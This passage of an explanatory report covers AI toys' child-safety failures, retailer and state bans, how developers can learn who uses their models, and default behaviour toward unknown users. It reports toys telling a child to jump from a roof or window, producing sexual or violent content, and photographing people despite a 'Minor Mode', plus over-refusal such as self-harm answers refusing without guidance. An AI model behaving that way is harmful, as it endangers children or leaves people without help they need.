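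Tests have found failure rates far higher than one in 1,000. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, on accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It found 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children, despite the toys' safeguards. Testers choose questions likely to cause trouble, so this is not the rate an ordinary child would encounter.

A filter that looks for forbidden words would struggle to catch some of these failures. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that when a tester posing as a child asked the Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it answered "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe. None of those words is inappropriate on its own. Bondu told a tester to ask a grown-up before touching sharp kitchen objects, but did not treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm.

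A content filter also doesn't limit what the toy records. PIRG found that Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The Ropet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents new photos.

### Removals by Amazon and eBay

On 23 November 2026, a coalition of more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed that they were safe. The coalition had counted more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. In its letter, it argued that sellers should have to show a toy is safe before it reaches children, instead of withdrawing products "one at a time after harm is found".

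Removing a single listing did not keep the plush bunny off Amazon. The British group Alliance 4 Children tested the toy and found that it suggested a child could consent to being touched for pleasure. Amazon took down the listing, but within 48 hours the toy was back under a different seller, according to the group's account in Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon then removed the second listing too. Barring all sellers from listing the toy would have prevented its return.

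By early December, Amazon had gone further and removed children's AI toys from eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Curio, Ropet and Miko. It said that brands need its approval before selling AI toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compared this to the screening Amazon might normally use for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

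The removals were broad, but some toys remained. For *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys*, Hale (2026) searched Amazon's US store and still found AI toys labelled for children. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Newsweek that a few had been missed and called on Amazon to make its approval process transparent. Without knowing the requirements, parents can't tell whether approval involves an hour-long conversation with the toy or a form that the manufacturer fills in.

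Amazon's statement also refers to approving brands. If Amazon doesn't also approve each product, a brand could get approval with one toy and then sell another. The brand could also replace the model in an approved toy through a software update, so the approval would need to cover updates too.

*eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December eBay banned toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot". The ban followed tests by NBC News and PIRG. In one, a plush cat from Contixo, marketed for children as young as three, produced graphic descriptions of sexual violence and executions when prompted. eBay's ban applies worldwide, while *Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026) reports that Amazon's removals cover only the United States and Canada, so they did not protect families shopping on Amazon's British site when eBay announced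 its ban.

Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. This approach depends on the quality of the certificates, but unlike eBay's ban, it can allow well-made toys.

### California's ban and the limits of an age label

Retailers can reverse their own policies whenever they like, but they will have to follow the laws that two US states have passed. In September 2026, California's governor signed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain AI companion chatbot toys. New York followed in November with a five-year moratorium. Amazon has said it will not sell the toys in California once that state's law takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

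| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | Certain AI companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16 | Certain AI chatbot toys intended for children aged 12 and under |
| What the law prohibits | Manufacture and sale | Manufacture, distribution and sale |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Length | Four years | Five years |

As Giella describes them, both laws depend on whom a toy is intended for. The coalition's request was broader, because it also covered chatbot toys that under-16s would probably use, even if the seller did not market them to that age group. The difference matters when a seller says a toy is for adults but children can be expected to use it.

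Many of the Amazon listings the coalition found already gave inconsistent ages, promoting toys for children as young as three but showing an age setting of 16 to 18. A regulator could catch these toys by looking at the pictures and the rest of the listing, but not by looking only at the age setting. AI companions marketed to adults also remained on Amazon after the removals, and some of them may end up with children.

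A ban on sales does not cover toys that families already own, or other ways a child can talk to the same model, such as a parent's phone. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn families who already own the toys and offer them refunds. The law should at least make it harder to buy a talking bear by mistake for a four-year-old in California.

State Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced California's bill, described it as a pause to allow time to put proper protections in place. Four years will be long enough only if someone uses the time to write a safety standard and test toys against it. Otherwise, the same products could return to the market when the ban expires.

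### Which points of control worked?

| Point of control | What it stopped | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | No toy directly, though they gave OpenAI grounds to suspend FoloToy | At least five toys that claimed to use Gemini despite Google's ban |
| Vetting at sign-up | Nothing that PIRG's test could show | An applicant called "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which four companies let in without asking about its product |
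| Content filters | Inappropriate conversations with Kumma in 2026 | Explicit answers from the Alilo bunny and GoLabs panda, especially in long conversations |
| Suspension | Sales of FoloToy's products, for less than two weeks | Alilo, which according to OpenAI had no account to suspend |
| Retailer approval | Children's toys from eight brands on Amazon in the United States and Canada | Some toys labelled for children, and Amazon's sites in other countries |
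| Sales ban | Nothing yet, apart from Amazon's promise to comply in California | Toys already in homes, and possibly toys with an adult age label |

The table probably underrates terms and vetting because it leaves out the companies they deterred. A company that read Google's ban and decided not to make a toy, for example, would not appear in a PIRG report. But relying on terms is a mistake if the developer doesn't check whether customers follow them. A ban that several toymakers openly ignore may do more harm than no ban if it leads parents to think that Google keeps its model out of toys.

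Retailers removed more toys in a week than developers are known to have stopped through their terms in a year. Retailers can remove a toy without knowing which model it uses or how its maker got access, the facts that OpenAI and FoloToy dispute. However, they have little power over products that don't reach users through shops, such as the homework helper.

Retailers also remove toys indiscriminately. Amazon took down Miko's toys along with Alilo's, although PIRG had found improvements in the Miko 3. The toy was less likely than before to protest when a researcher ended a conversation, and parents could switch the chatbot off completely. Miko says PIRG's report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. A filter can block a single harmful reply and leave the rest of the conversation alone. Filters are therefore worth improving even where a ban is in force, since the same models will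 go on answering children through other products.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report, and Amazon and eBay acted after a public campaign and tests by PIRG and NBC News. None of the main interventions began with a developer's own announcement. Independent testing is therefore also a control, although a consumer group that tests seven toys a year can't cover a market where one retailer lists more than 50.

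### The case for open sign-up

When anyone with a credit card can use a model, a teacher can try out an idea in an evening, and a two-person company can compare several models before choosing one. If each provider required a three-week review, the teacher would probably give up, and the small company might lose a school contract to a larger one. Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, could easily afford the lawyers and safety staff to get through one. Strict vetting could therefore leave the biggest companies to make children's products without making those products any safer.

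Vetting is also a poor way to judge a product that doesn't exist yet. FoloToy could have honestly described Kumma as a friendly bear that tells stories, but its faults appeared only in conversation. A developer would learn more about a toy's safety from testing the finished product than from reading an application.

Well-made products might also benefit children. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes a year-long University of Cambridge study in which researchers observed children under five playing with generative AI toys and found that such toys could support language and communication. Combs (2025) notes in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* that PIRG itself acknowledges AI's potential benefits. According to Education Week, 49% of parents have bought such a toy or are considering one.

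The Cambridge study also found that the toys could misunderstand children, respond inappropriately to their emotions and play badly at make-believe. It concluded that the toymakers had not designed them with children's psychological safety in mind. The potential benefits are a reason to allow better toys, but not to leave the current ones unchecked.

A developer can keep most of the advantages of open sign-up and still ask whether a product is meant for children. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50,000 companies and hobbyists open API accounts each month and that one in 200 plans a product for minors. Reviewing every application for half an hour would take 25,000 hours, the work of more than 150 full-time staff. If the developer asks everyone whether their product is for minors and reviews only the 250 who answer yes, the reviews would take 125 hours, which one person could do in a month.

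Some applicants would lie, but the question would still be useful because a false answer would give the developer grounds to close an account without arguing about what counts as keeping minors safe. Honest applicants could start building immediately with adult testers, and the developer could withhold permission to sell to children until it had seen test results from long conversations. The teacher would still have a prototype the same evening, and the education company could test the homework helper while it waited for approval.

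This system would miss companies that don't expect children to use their products. The education company could truthfully answer that its helper is for teenagers, and nobody would learn that the nine-year-old sister uses it.

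## Can a developer find out who is using its model?

When a developer asks a customer about children at sign-up, it learns what the customer plans to build, but not who will end up using the product. The customer, and often several other companies, stand between the developer and those users.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. In the homework example, the model's developer deals with the cloud marketplace and may know that the education company buys there. It probably knows little about the school district, which is three steps away, or the pupils, who are four steps away.

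The district also has only part of the information, since it knows its pupils but can't inspect the developer's tests. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no company knows enough about both how a system is produced and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that companies probably withhold some of what they know about risks to protect commercial confidentiality.

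*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with system prompts. Several companies can each add instructions without seeing the others', and the end user usually sees none of them. Whoever runs the model receives all the instructions together, but can learn from them only if its contracts allow it to examine them.

### What a developer sees in each channel

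| How people reach the model | What the developer receives | What it can examine later | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Conversations, account details, stated age and times of use | Whatever its privacy policy lets it keep | Whether the account holder is the person typing |
| Its API | Requests under the integrator's account, including the system prompt | Requests, for as long as it keeps them | The integrator's own records, such as a pupil's school year |
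| Its API, with a no-retention contract | The same requests, while the model is answering | Billing totals, and perhaps the results of automated checks | Past conversations |
| A cloud marketplace, where the cloud company runs the model | Often only totals | The same totals | The requests, and sometimes the buyer's name |
| Downloaded weights | Download counts, at most | The same counts | Who runs a copy and who uses it |

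Under a no-retention contract, which a hospital has good reason to want, the developer doesn't store a customer's requests after the model has answered them. Software can still check each request as it passes through, but the developer can't review old conversations when someone reports a problem. If parents complained that a toy had talked to their child about knives, the developer couldn't find out how many other children had heard the same thing.

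### What conversations reveal about users

Developers already run classifiers on API traffic, mostly to detect prohibited content, but a nine-year-old's question about fractions contains none. A developer could train a classifier to estimate age from spelling, vocabulary or a mention of a teacher. It would mistake some adults for children and some children for adults, since a parent trying out a toy may write like a child, and an integrator's software may reword a child's question before sending it.

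The system prompt is probably a better clue to the audience than anything the child says, since it may describe, for example, a friendly bear for children aged three to six. A toymaker could hide its audience by leaving the age out, but the model would then give worse answers, because stating the age greatly improved models' answers in KIDBench, the benchmark of children's questions. Google, for example, could search system prompts for such descriptions with little effort to look for products that break its ban on building for minors.

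To see patterns across many conversations, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in stages so that staff don't have to read the conversations:

1. A language model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations that have similar descriptions.
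3. A model writes a title and a summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.

Clio matched 19,476 invented conversations to the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. It is also cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Clio also found a network of automated accounts producing spam, which nobody could have recognised from a single conversation. The same method could reveal a large group of primary-school homework questions in an app meant for adults.

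The results published by Tamkin and colleagues cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude's app. They exclude business plans, API customers and customers with no-retention contracts, the channels where a developer knows least about the users. Anthropic has since extended the method to a sample of API traffic for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The Index classifies the tasks people give the model, which are only indirect evidence of who those people are.

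Clio's privacy rules could also hide the users of an API product. A toy that 20,000 children talk to may have a single API account. If its conversations form a group of their own, Clio would discard the group for having too few accounts, although the rule exists to protect individuals. To avoid this, the developer would have to count end users instead of accounts.

### Identifiers for individual users

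An integrator can help with that count by attaching an identifier to each request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends sending a stable "safety identifier" for every end user but does not require it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't display the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the integrator can send a session identifier.

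The identifiers can also pass through an intermediary. Vercel runs a gateway that forwards requests to AI models, and its *Safety identifiers* explains how customers can include an identifier with each request.

With these identifiers, OpenAI can tell that 10,000 people are using a product and can block one of them without cutting off the whole company. It doesn't learn how old they are. A nine-year-old using her brother's tablet shares his identifier. If a product uses session identifiers, one child who visits every day for a month could look like 30 users.

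If the integrator knows a user's age range, it could add it to each request. It should then test the answers again, because information about users can change them in unintended ways. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of people, covering characteristics such as religion, ethnicity and health. The models described these groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt than in the user's message, and the difference was greater for larger models. The models are no longer current and the study did not focus on children, so its results justify testing an age description but not leaving it out.

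### Age prediction in ChatGPT

A developer can infer the age of people who use its own app from their behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced that OpenAI would estimate whether each account on ChatGPT's consumer plans belonged to someone under 18. The model uses the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation.

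If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers. OpenAI says it chooses the safer experience when it is unsure. Adults can remove the restrictions by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document.

OpenAI says the prediction "is not perfect", but neither page gives an error rate. The only public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which found that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. That figure may be out of date, and it doesn't include how often the system mistakes adults for minors, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports also happens.

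More recent tests suggest that the system can miss obvious evidence. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described repeated tests over many days with accounts that testers had registered as belonging to adults. None switched to the teenage version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. These results don't give a failure rate for real teenagers, because test accounts may lack the long history that the prediction relies on, although a child's new account would lack it too.

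Errors are also easier to correct when ChatGPT treats an adult as a teenager, because the adult gets a message and has a reason to complain. Teenagers treated as adults get no message and may prefer the result.

Age prediction separates people under 18 from adults, so even a correct prediction would give the nine-year-old the protections of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI designed for ages 13 to 17. It also covers only ChatGPT's own accounts, so it doesn't help with a toy or the homework helper.

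### Age signals from phones and tablets

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will require operating systems to ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up a device. Apps will then request an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. As signed in October 2025, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a deadline of 1 July 2027 for devices already in use before that year.

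This could give the education company better information than it has now, without making pupils prove their age to every app. However, the Act doesn't require proof of the age entered, and the bracket describes the person the device was set up for. The nine-year-old would appear to be 15 if she used her brother's tablet. A talking bear that a parent sets up through a phone app could appear to have an adult user.

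The signal goes to the company behind the app, so a developer would receive it for its own chatbot but not for an integrator's product. The Act also restricts sharing the signal with third parties. The education company could still use the bracket itself, for instance to choose between two system prompts.

### Why half the alarms can be false

A classifier that seems accurate can still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has one million users, of whom 5% are under 13, and that a classifier catches 90% of these children but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 45,000 children and 47,500 people aged 13 or older, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

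| | Under 13 | 13 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45,000 | 47,500 | 92,500 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 902,500 | 907,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Just under half of the people it flags are children. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 19 times as many older users as children, so a small error rate among them still produces a large number of mistakes. In general:

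share of flags that are correct = (share of children × catch rate) ÷ (share of children × catch rate + share of others × false-alarm rate)

If 1% of users were under 13, only 15% of the people flagged by the same classifier would actually be that young. A developer therefore can't judge a classifier from its error rates alone. The developer also needs a rough idea of what share of users are children, which is what it was trying to find out.

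Repeated checks can cause more false alarms. OpenAI's predictions can change over time, so an adult correctly classified in March may be treated as a teenager in June. If a classifier checked every adult once a month with an independent 5% chance of error, it would wrongly flag 46% of them at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). The real figure would be lower because the classifier would tend to misclassify the same people repeatedly, such as adults who do homework with their children every evening. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once its owner has verified their age.

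The developer's response to a flag should depend on these numbers. Offering simpler explanations to 47,500 older users by mistake would annoy some of them. Closing their accounts would be much harder to justify, and would still leave 5,000 children using the service as before.

### Surveys, reports and test purchases

Surveys provide some of the best evidence about users, and they don't depend on data from the developer's servers. They can reach people whatever channel they use, including downloaded models and unauthorised resellers. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a 2026 survey in which 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots and 40% of the age group mentioned ChatGPT, which is good evidence that many minors use it. But surveys only work for products that people can name, and a pupil who talks to a chatbot presented as a cartoon owl probably doesn't know which company's model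 it uses. This survey also did not include the three-year-olds for whom some AI toys are made.

Integrators can report who their customers are, how many users they have and what complaints they receive. The education company knows that its helper is in schools and could easily tell the developer. It could report less reliably on the textbook publisher's readers, and it couldn't report the sister's use unless someone had told it about her. Developers don't always get such reports, as IBM and Writer acknowledged in the transparency index.

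Cobbe and colleagues conclude that "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, and monitoring for misuse let a provider see only one or two steps further along the chain. To see beyond that, a developer needs each company in the chain to ask its own customers and pass on the answers, which flow-down clauses could require.

A developer can bypass the chain by buying a toy in a shop and talking to it for an hour to learn how the finished product treats a child. If the developer also said an unusual sentence to the toy and then found those words in its own API traffic, it would know which account was behind the product. This might help in a case like the Alilo bunny's, where OpenAI said it had seen no API activity from the toymaker's domain.

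If the sentence didn't appear, the toy might be using another developer's model, or the same model through a cloud company or a no-retention contract. A developer also learns little from test purchases about how many children own a toy. Test purchases work best for products that anyone can buy, and a developer can't buy access to a hospital's internal software or a military system.

### A known customer with an unknown use: Claude in Maven

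A developer may know which organisation is using its model but not what the organisation does with the answers. Maven, a US military system built by the software company Palantir, helps select targets and reportedly ran Claude during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in that war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

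In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The public therefore does not know whether Claude contributed.

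In this chain, Palantir is the integrator and the military is the deployer. None of the methods for counting users or estimating their ages would have answered the question about the strike. Even a complete record of Claude's conversations might not have, because it would show the questions and answers but not whether an officer relied on them. Only the military could compare that record with what the officer did.

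Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

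The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. As of mid-November, the appeals court's ruling stood.

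If the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, Anthropic would still have needed a way to check whether the Pentagon was following them. Anthropic could not have relied on its ordinary monitoring, because a military customer has reasons not to let a supplier watch its operations. The parties could have agreed on an inspector with security clearance instead.

### Privacy and confidentiality

Civilian customers also have reasons to object to closer monitoring. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and family problems, and a system that looks for children has to examine everybody's messages to find them. It may also create a list of children's accounts, which would be valuable to people who should not have it. OpenAI called its age-check plans "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy trade-off, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.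 Persona, which runs the checks for OpenAI, deletes the adult's selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it, but the adult still has to trust both companies.

Integrators have commercial secrets too. A developer that studied the education company's system prompt and its users' questions could build a competing homework helper. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers sometimes use customers' data for their own purposes while describing themselves in contracts as mere processors of it. An integrator that reads such a contract may reasonably choose a no-retention agreement, which leaves the developer knowing less than before.

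One reply is that a developer often needs only totals. To decide whether to test a model with children, it has to know roughly how many children use it, not which accounts are theirs. A classifier can provide this even if half of its individual flags are wrong, provided that the developer knows its error rates. In the example with one million users, it flagged 9.25% of them. The correction is:

share of children = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%

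The developer could delete the individual flags and keep only the total. But small mistakes in the error rates can change the estimate a lot. If the true false-alarm rate were 7% instead of 5%, the same 9.25% would mean that only 2.7% of users were children. This is a good reason to measure classifiers' errors carefully and publish them, which OpenAI has not done for age prediction.

Totals and summaries still carry some privacy risk. Tamkin and colleagues found no groups containing private information in an audit of 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that Clio's written summaries are difficult to combine with formal guarantees such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's output. Plain counts, such as the percentage of users under 13, should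 reveal less than written summaries, especially if the developer doesn't publish them for small groups.

The integrator could also do the checking. The education company already holds the pupils' conversations and has a contract with their school. It could run a classifier on those conversations and report to the developer that, for example, 3% of evening conversations seem to come from younger children. The developer would get the figure it needs without seeing any messages. Unlike a developer that sees only totals, the company could also act on individual cases, for example by asking the district to set up a separate login for a child.

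This arrangement has a weakness, because an integrator may lose sales if it finds children using a product that isn't meant for them. The developer should therefore check some of the reports itself. If a product is on open sale, the developer can make test purchases, which don't involve reading any customer's conversations. For the homework helper, it could ask the district to let an independent tester use a pupil's tablet for an afternoon.

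## How should a model behave when it cannot tell who is using it?

A developer may eventually learn that 5% of a product's users are children, but the model has to answer each of them immediately. Often its only evidence about the user is the message and the integrator's system prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention the audience, the model relies on assumptions about its user that it acquired in training.

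Training creates these assumptions even if nobody writes them down. A developer gives the model examples of good answers, or scores its attempts and reinforces the best ones. If the scorers have a well-informed adult in mind, the model learns to write for that adult and will tend to use the same vocabulary and leave out the same warnings when a nine-year-old asks.

### OpenAI's rules for unknown users

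OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and through the API. The October 2025 edition has detailed rules relevant to users the model cannot identify. OpenAI has since updated the document, most recently on 18 August 2026. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concerning users were new principles for teenagers.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model reached through the API can't know whether there is an end user separate from the integrator. A missing system prompt could mean that a programmer is experimenting, that a script will copy the answer into a database, or that a toymaker wrote no instructions. The model should generally assume that users have the goals and preferences of "an average, reasonable human being" and avoid unnecessary questions. This rule doesn't mention age, though it probably brings an adult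 to mind.

OpenAI's examples show that the right default also depends on the question. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should avoid spoiling the belief, because the user could be a child or a parent with a child listening. If someone on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw, the model should assume they are a beginner. But it should give a factual answer to a question about what happens during sexual intercourse, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

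The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, which determines what an integrator can change. OpenAI calls what an integrator writes in its system prompt a "developer" instruction and reserves "system" for its own instructions.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica or gore, except in contexts such as medicine, news or art |
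| Developer | The integrator | A maths tutor must not give pupils the answer |
| User | The integrator or the end user, by saying so | No gratuitous insults |
| Guideline | The same people, and context can be enough | No swearing |

An integrator can allow insults in a comedy app, but not erotica. Guidelines are the easiest rules to lift by accident. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to allow swearing, so it may swear when a nine-year-old makes that request and gives no other clue to her age.

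An integrator can also tell the model who its users are. In one of OpenAI's examples, the instructions describe the user as a ninth-grade algebra student who should get hints but not solutions. If the student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) lists subjects that need extra care, including self-harm, sexualised role play, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), ChatGPT automatically moves people to its teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its age prediction flags them.

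According to a copy of the December edition on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, "the system" may instruct a model to follow the under-18 principles in a particular conversation. An integrator could presumably include a similar instruction in its own prompt. If it doesn't, a 15-year-old may get a guarded answer in ChatGPT but, in an app built on the same model, get the answer meant for an adult to the same question.

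### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic published its equivalent document, called Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is over 35,000 tokens long. A user had already got Claude to recite an earlier version, which Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed the company had used in training. An assumption learned in training is present even when the system prompt is empty.

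*Living constitutions* (2026), a study of AI constitutions, describes Anthropic's as favouring good judgment over rigid rules. Anthropic argues for every value or rule, and leaves compliance with its more specific guidelines open because it expects them to change.

OpenAI is wary of relying too heavily on a model's values. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its ranking also lets integrators, such as the education company behind the homework helper, check which defaults they may change before they write a prompt.

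Judgment can cover cases no rule anticipated, such as a nine-year-old using a product for teenagers. But this works only if the model identifies the relevant clues and gives them the right weight, which an integrator can't check by reading the constitution. The two approaches differ in degree, since OpenAI also tells its models to consider context and the intent behind instructions. An integrator has to test the model in either case. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

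### When is caution the better default?

Suppose a model can give either a full answer or a guarded one that leaves out details a vulnerable person might act on. Let p be the chance that the user is vulnerable, H the harm a full answer would do to that user, and C the cost of a guarded answer to anyone else. The expected cost of a full answer is p × H, and the expected cost of a guarded answer is (1 − p) × C. Caution is better when

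p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H).

If H is 50 and C is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The guarded answer is then the better default even if 97 out of 100 people asking would prefer the full one.

The right default for the same question can vary with the distribution channel. The table applies these values of H and C to a question about how many painkillers someone can safely take. The shares of vulnerable users are invented.

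| Product | Vulnerable users | Cost of 1,000 full answers | Cost of 1,000 guarded answers | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tool for pharmacists | 0.1% | 50 | 999 | Full |
| General chatbot for adults | 1% | 500 | 990 | Full |
| Homework helper | 10% | 5,000 | 900 | Guarded |
| Talking bear | 95% | 47,500 | 50 | Guarded |

A single default for all four products will be wrong for some of them. The harms can also vary by product. A pharmacist treating an overdose may need the exact figure urgently, so the harm from a guarded answer could be far greater than 1. If it were 25, the threshold would rise to 33%.

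The relevant p is the share of vulnerable people among those who ask the question, which may be much higher than their share of all users. Suppose 1% of an app's users have an eating disorder and are ten times as likely as other users to ask for a very low calorie target. They would make up about 9% of the people asking, so the default for that question should be cautious, even though 1% is below the threshold.

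Something the user says can have the same effect. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond with concern and suggest a crisis line rather than name a shop, even though most people who buy rope are in no danger.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that a guarded answer does no harm to a vulnerable user, which is often false. If the guarded answer causes an amount of harm R, the threshold becomes C ÷ (C + H − R), provided R is smaller than H. With R at 40, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. If R is as large as H, a guarded answer does not protect even vulnerable users.

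In the KIDBench tests, Arif and colleagues found that 84% of answers to questions about self-harm involved a refusal without adequate guidance. A child who gets such an answer may not ask anyone else.

The formula also compares only full and guarded answers, but a model can give a partial one. For the painkiller question, a partial answer could give the maximum dose on the packet, warn against exceeding it and add the number of a poison helpline. Suppose this reduces the harm to a vulnerable user from 50 to 5 and does 0.1 of harm to everyone else. For the general chatbot, the total harm from 1,000 partial answers would be 149, compared with 500 for full answers and 990 for guarded ones. With these figures, the partial answer does the least harm whenever the share of vulnerable users is between about 0.2% and 15%.

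A model that can write good partial answers therefore needs much less information about its users. The tooth fairy answer works for the same reason. Adults lose almost nothing by getting it, so it is a sensible default even if few of the people asking are children.

### The dispute over cautious defaults

Cautious defaults protect users the model hasn't been told about. A toymaker may forget to mention children in its prompt, and nobody describing a product's audience would list a nine-year-old who borrows a tablet. Adults are also better able to correct a mistake. A nurse who gets a vague answer can explain what she needs, but a child may not realise that an answer was unsuitable. OpenAI quotes Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, urging developers to "take a more protective approach for younger users".

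The objection to such defaults is that they treat most users, who are adults, as children. At a 2% threshold, up to 49 adults may get a guarded answer for every child protected. The formula adds up these small burdens but doesn't capture how it feels for an adult to have every question about sex, medicine or alcohol handled as if a child had asked it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* lists "Avoid being condescending or patronizing" among the rules in a simplified version of the Model Spec. OpenAI also warns that avoiding topics could, if repeated at scale, exclude some viewpoints from public life.

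Refusals can do more damage to professional tools than to chatbots. A program that sorts abusive messages for human moderators is useless if the model refuses to read them. OpenAI partly deals with this by telling its models to translate, summarise or classify sensitive material that the user has supplied, on the grounds that the user already has it. This doesn't help the pharmacist, who needs the model to provide the information.

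OpenAI gives integrators broad freedom to restrict their products, trusting that those that restrict too much will lose customers. This is plausible for an app that adults choose for themselves, but less convincing for pupils, who can't switch homework helpers if their district chose the one they use. Competition also does little to correct a product that is too permissive with children, since children are unlikely to complain about it.

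The objections apply more strongly to refusals than to caution that barely inconveniences adults. It therefore makes sense for a model to use simple safety warnings and careful wording everywhere, but to withhold information only in channels where vulnerable users are common or the possible harm is very large.

### Asking the user

The simplest way to reduce the uncertainty is to ask the user. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) lists asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" among the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. But OpenAI forbids the model from asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Someone planning harm could lie, and an honest user might feel accused.

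Asking users their age has a similar weakness, because a teenager who wants the adult version has a reason to lie. The nine-year-old sister would probably tell the truth, since she has no such reason. But asking only helps if the system acts on the answer, and testers who told ChatGPT they were 13 remained in the adult version.

Questions about what a person needs are often more useful than questions about who they are. The homework helper could ask whether the pupil has learned to find a common denominator. The answer would help it choose an explanation for the sister, or for a 15-year-old who had missed the lesson, without either having to reveal their age.

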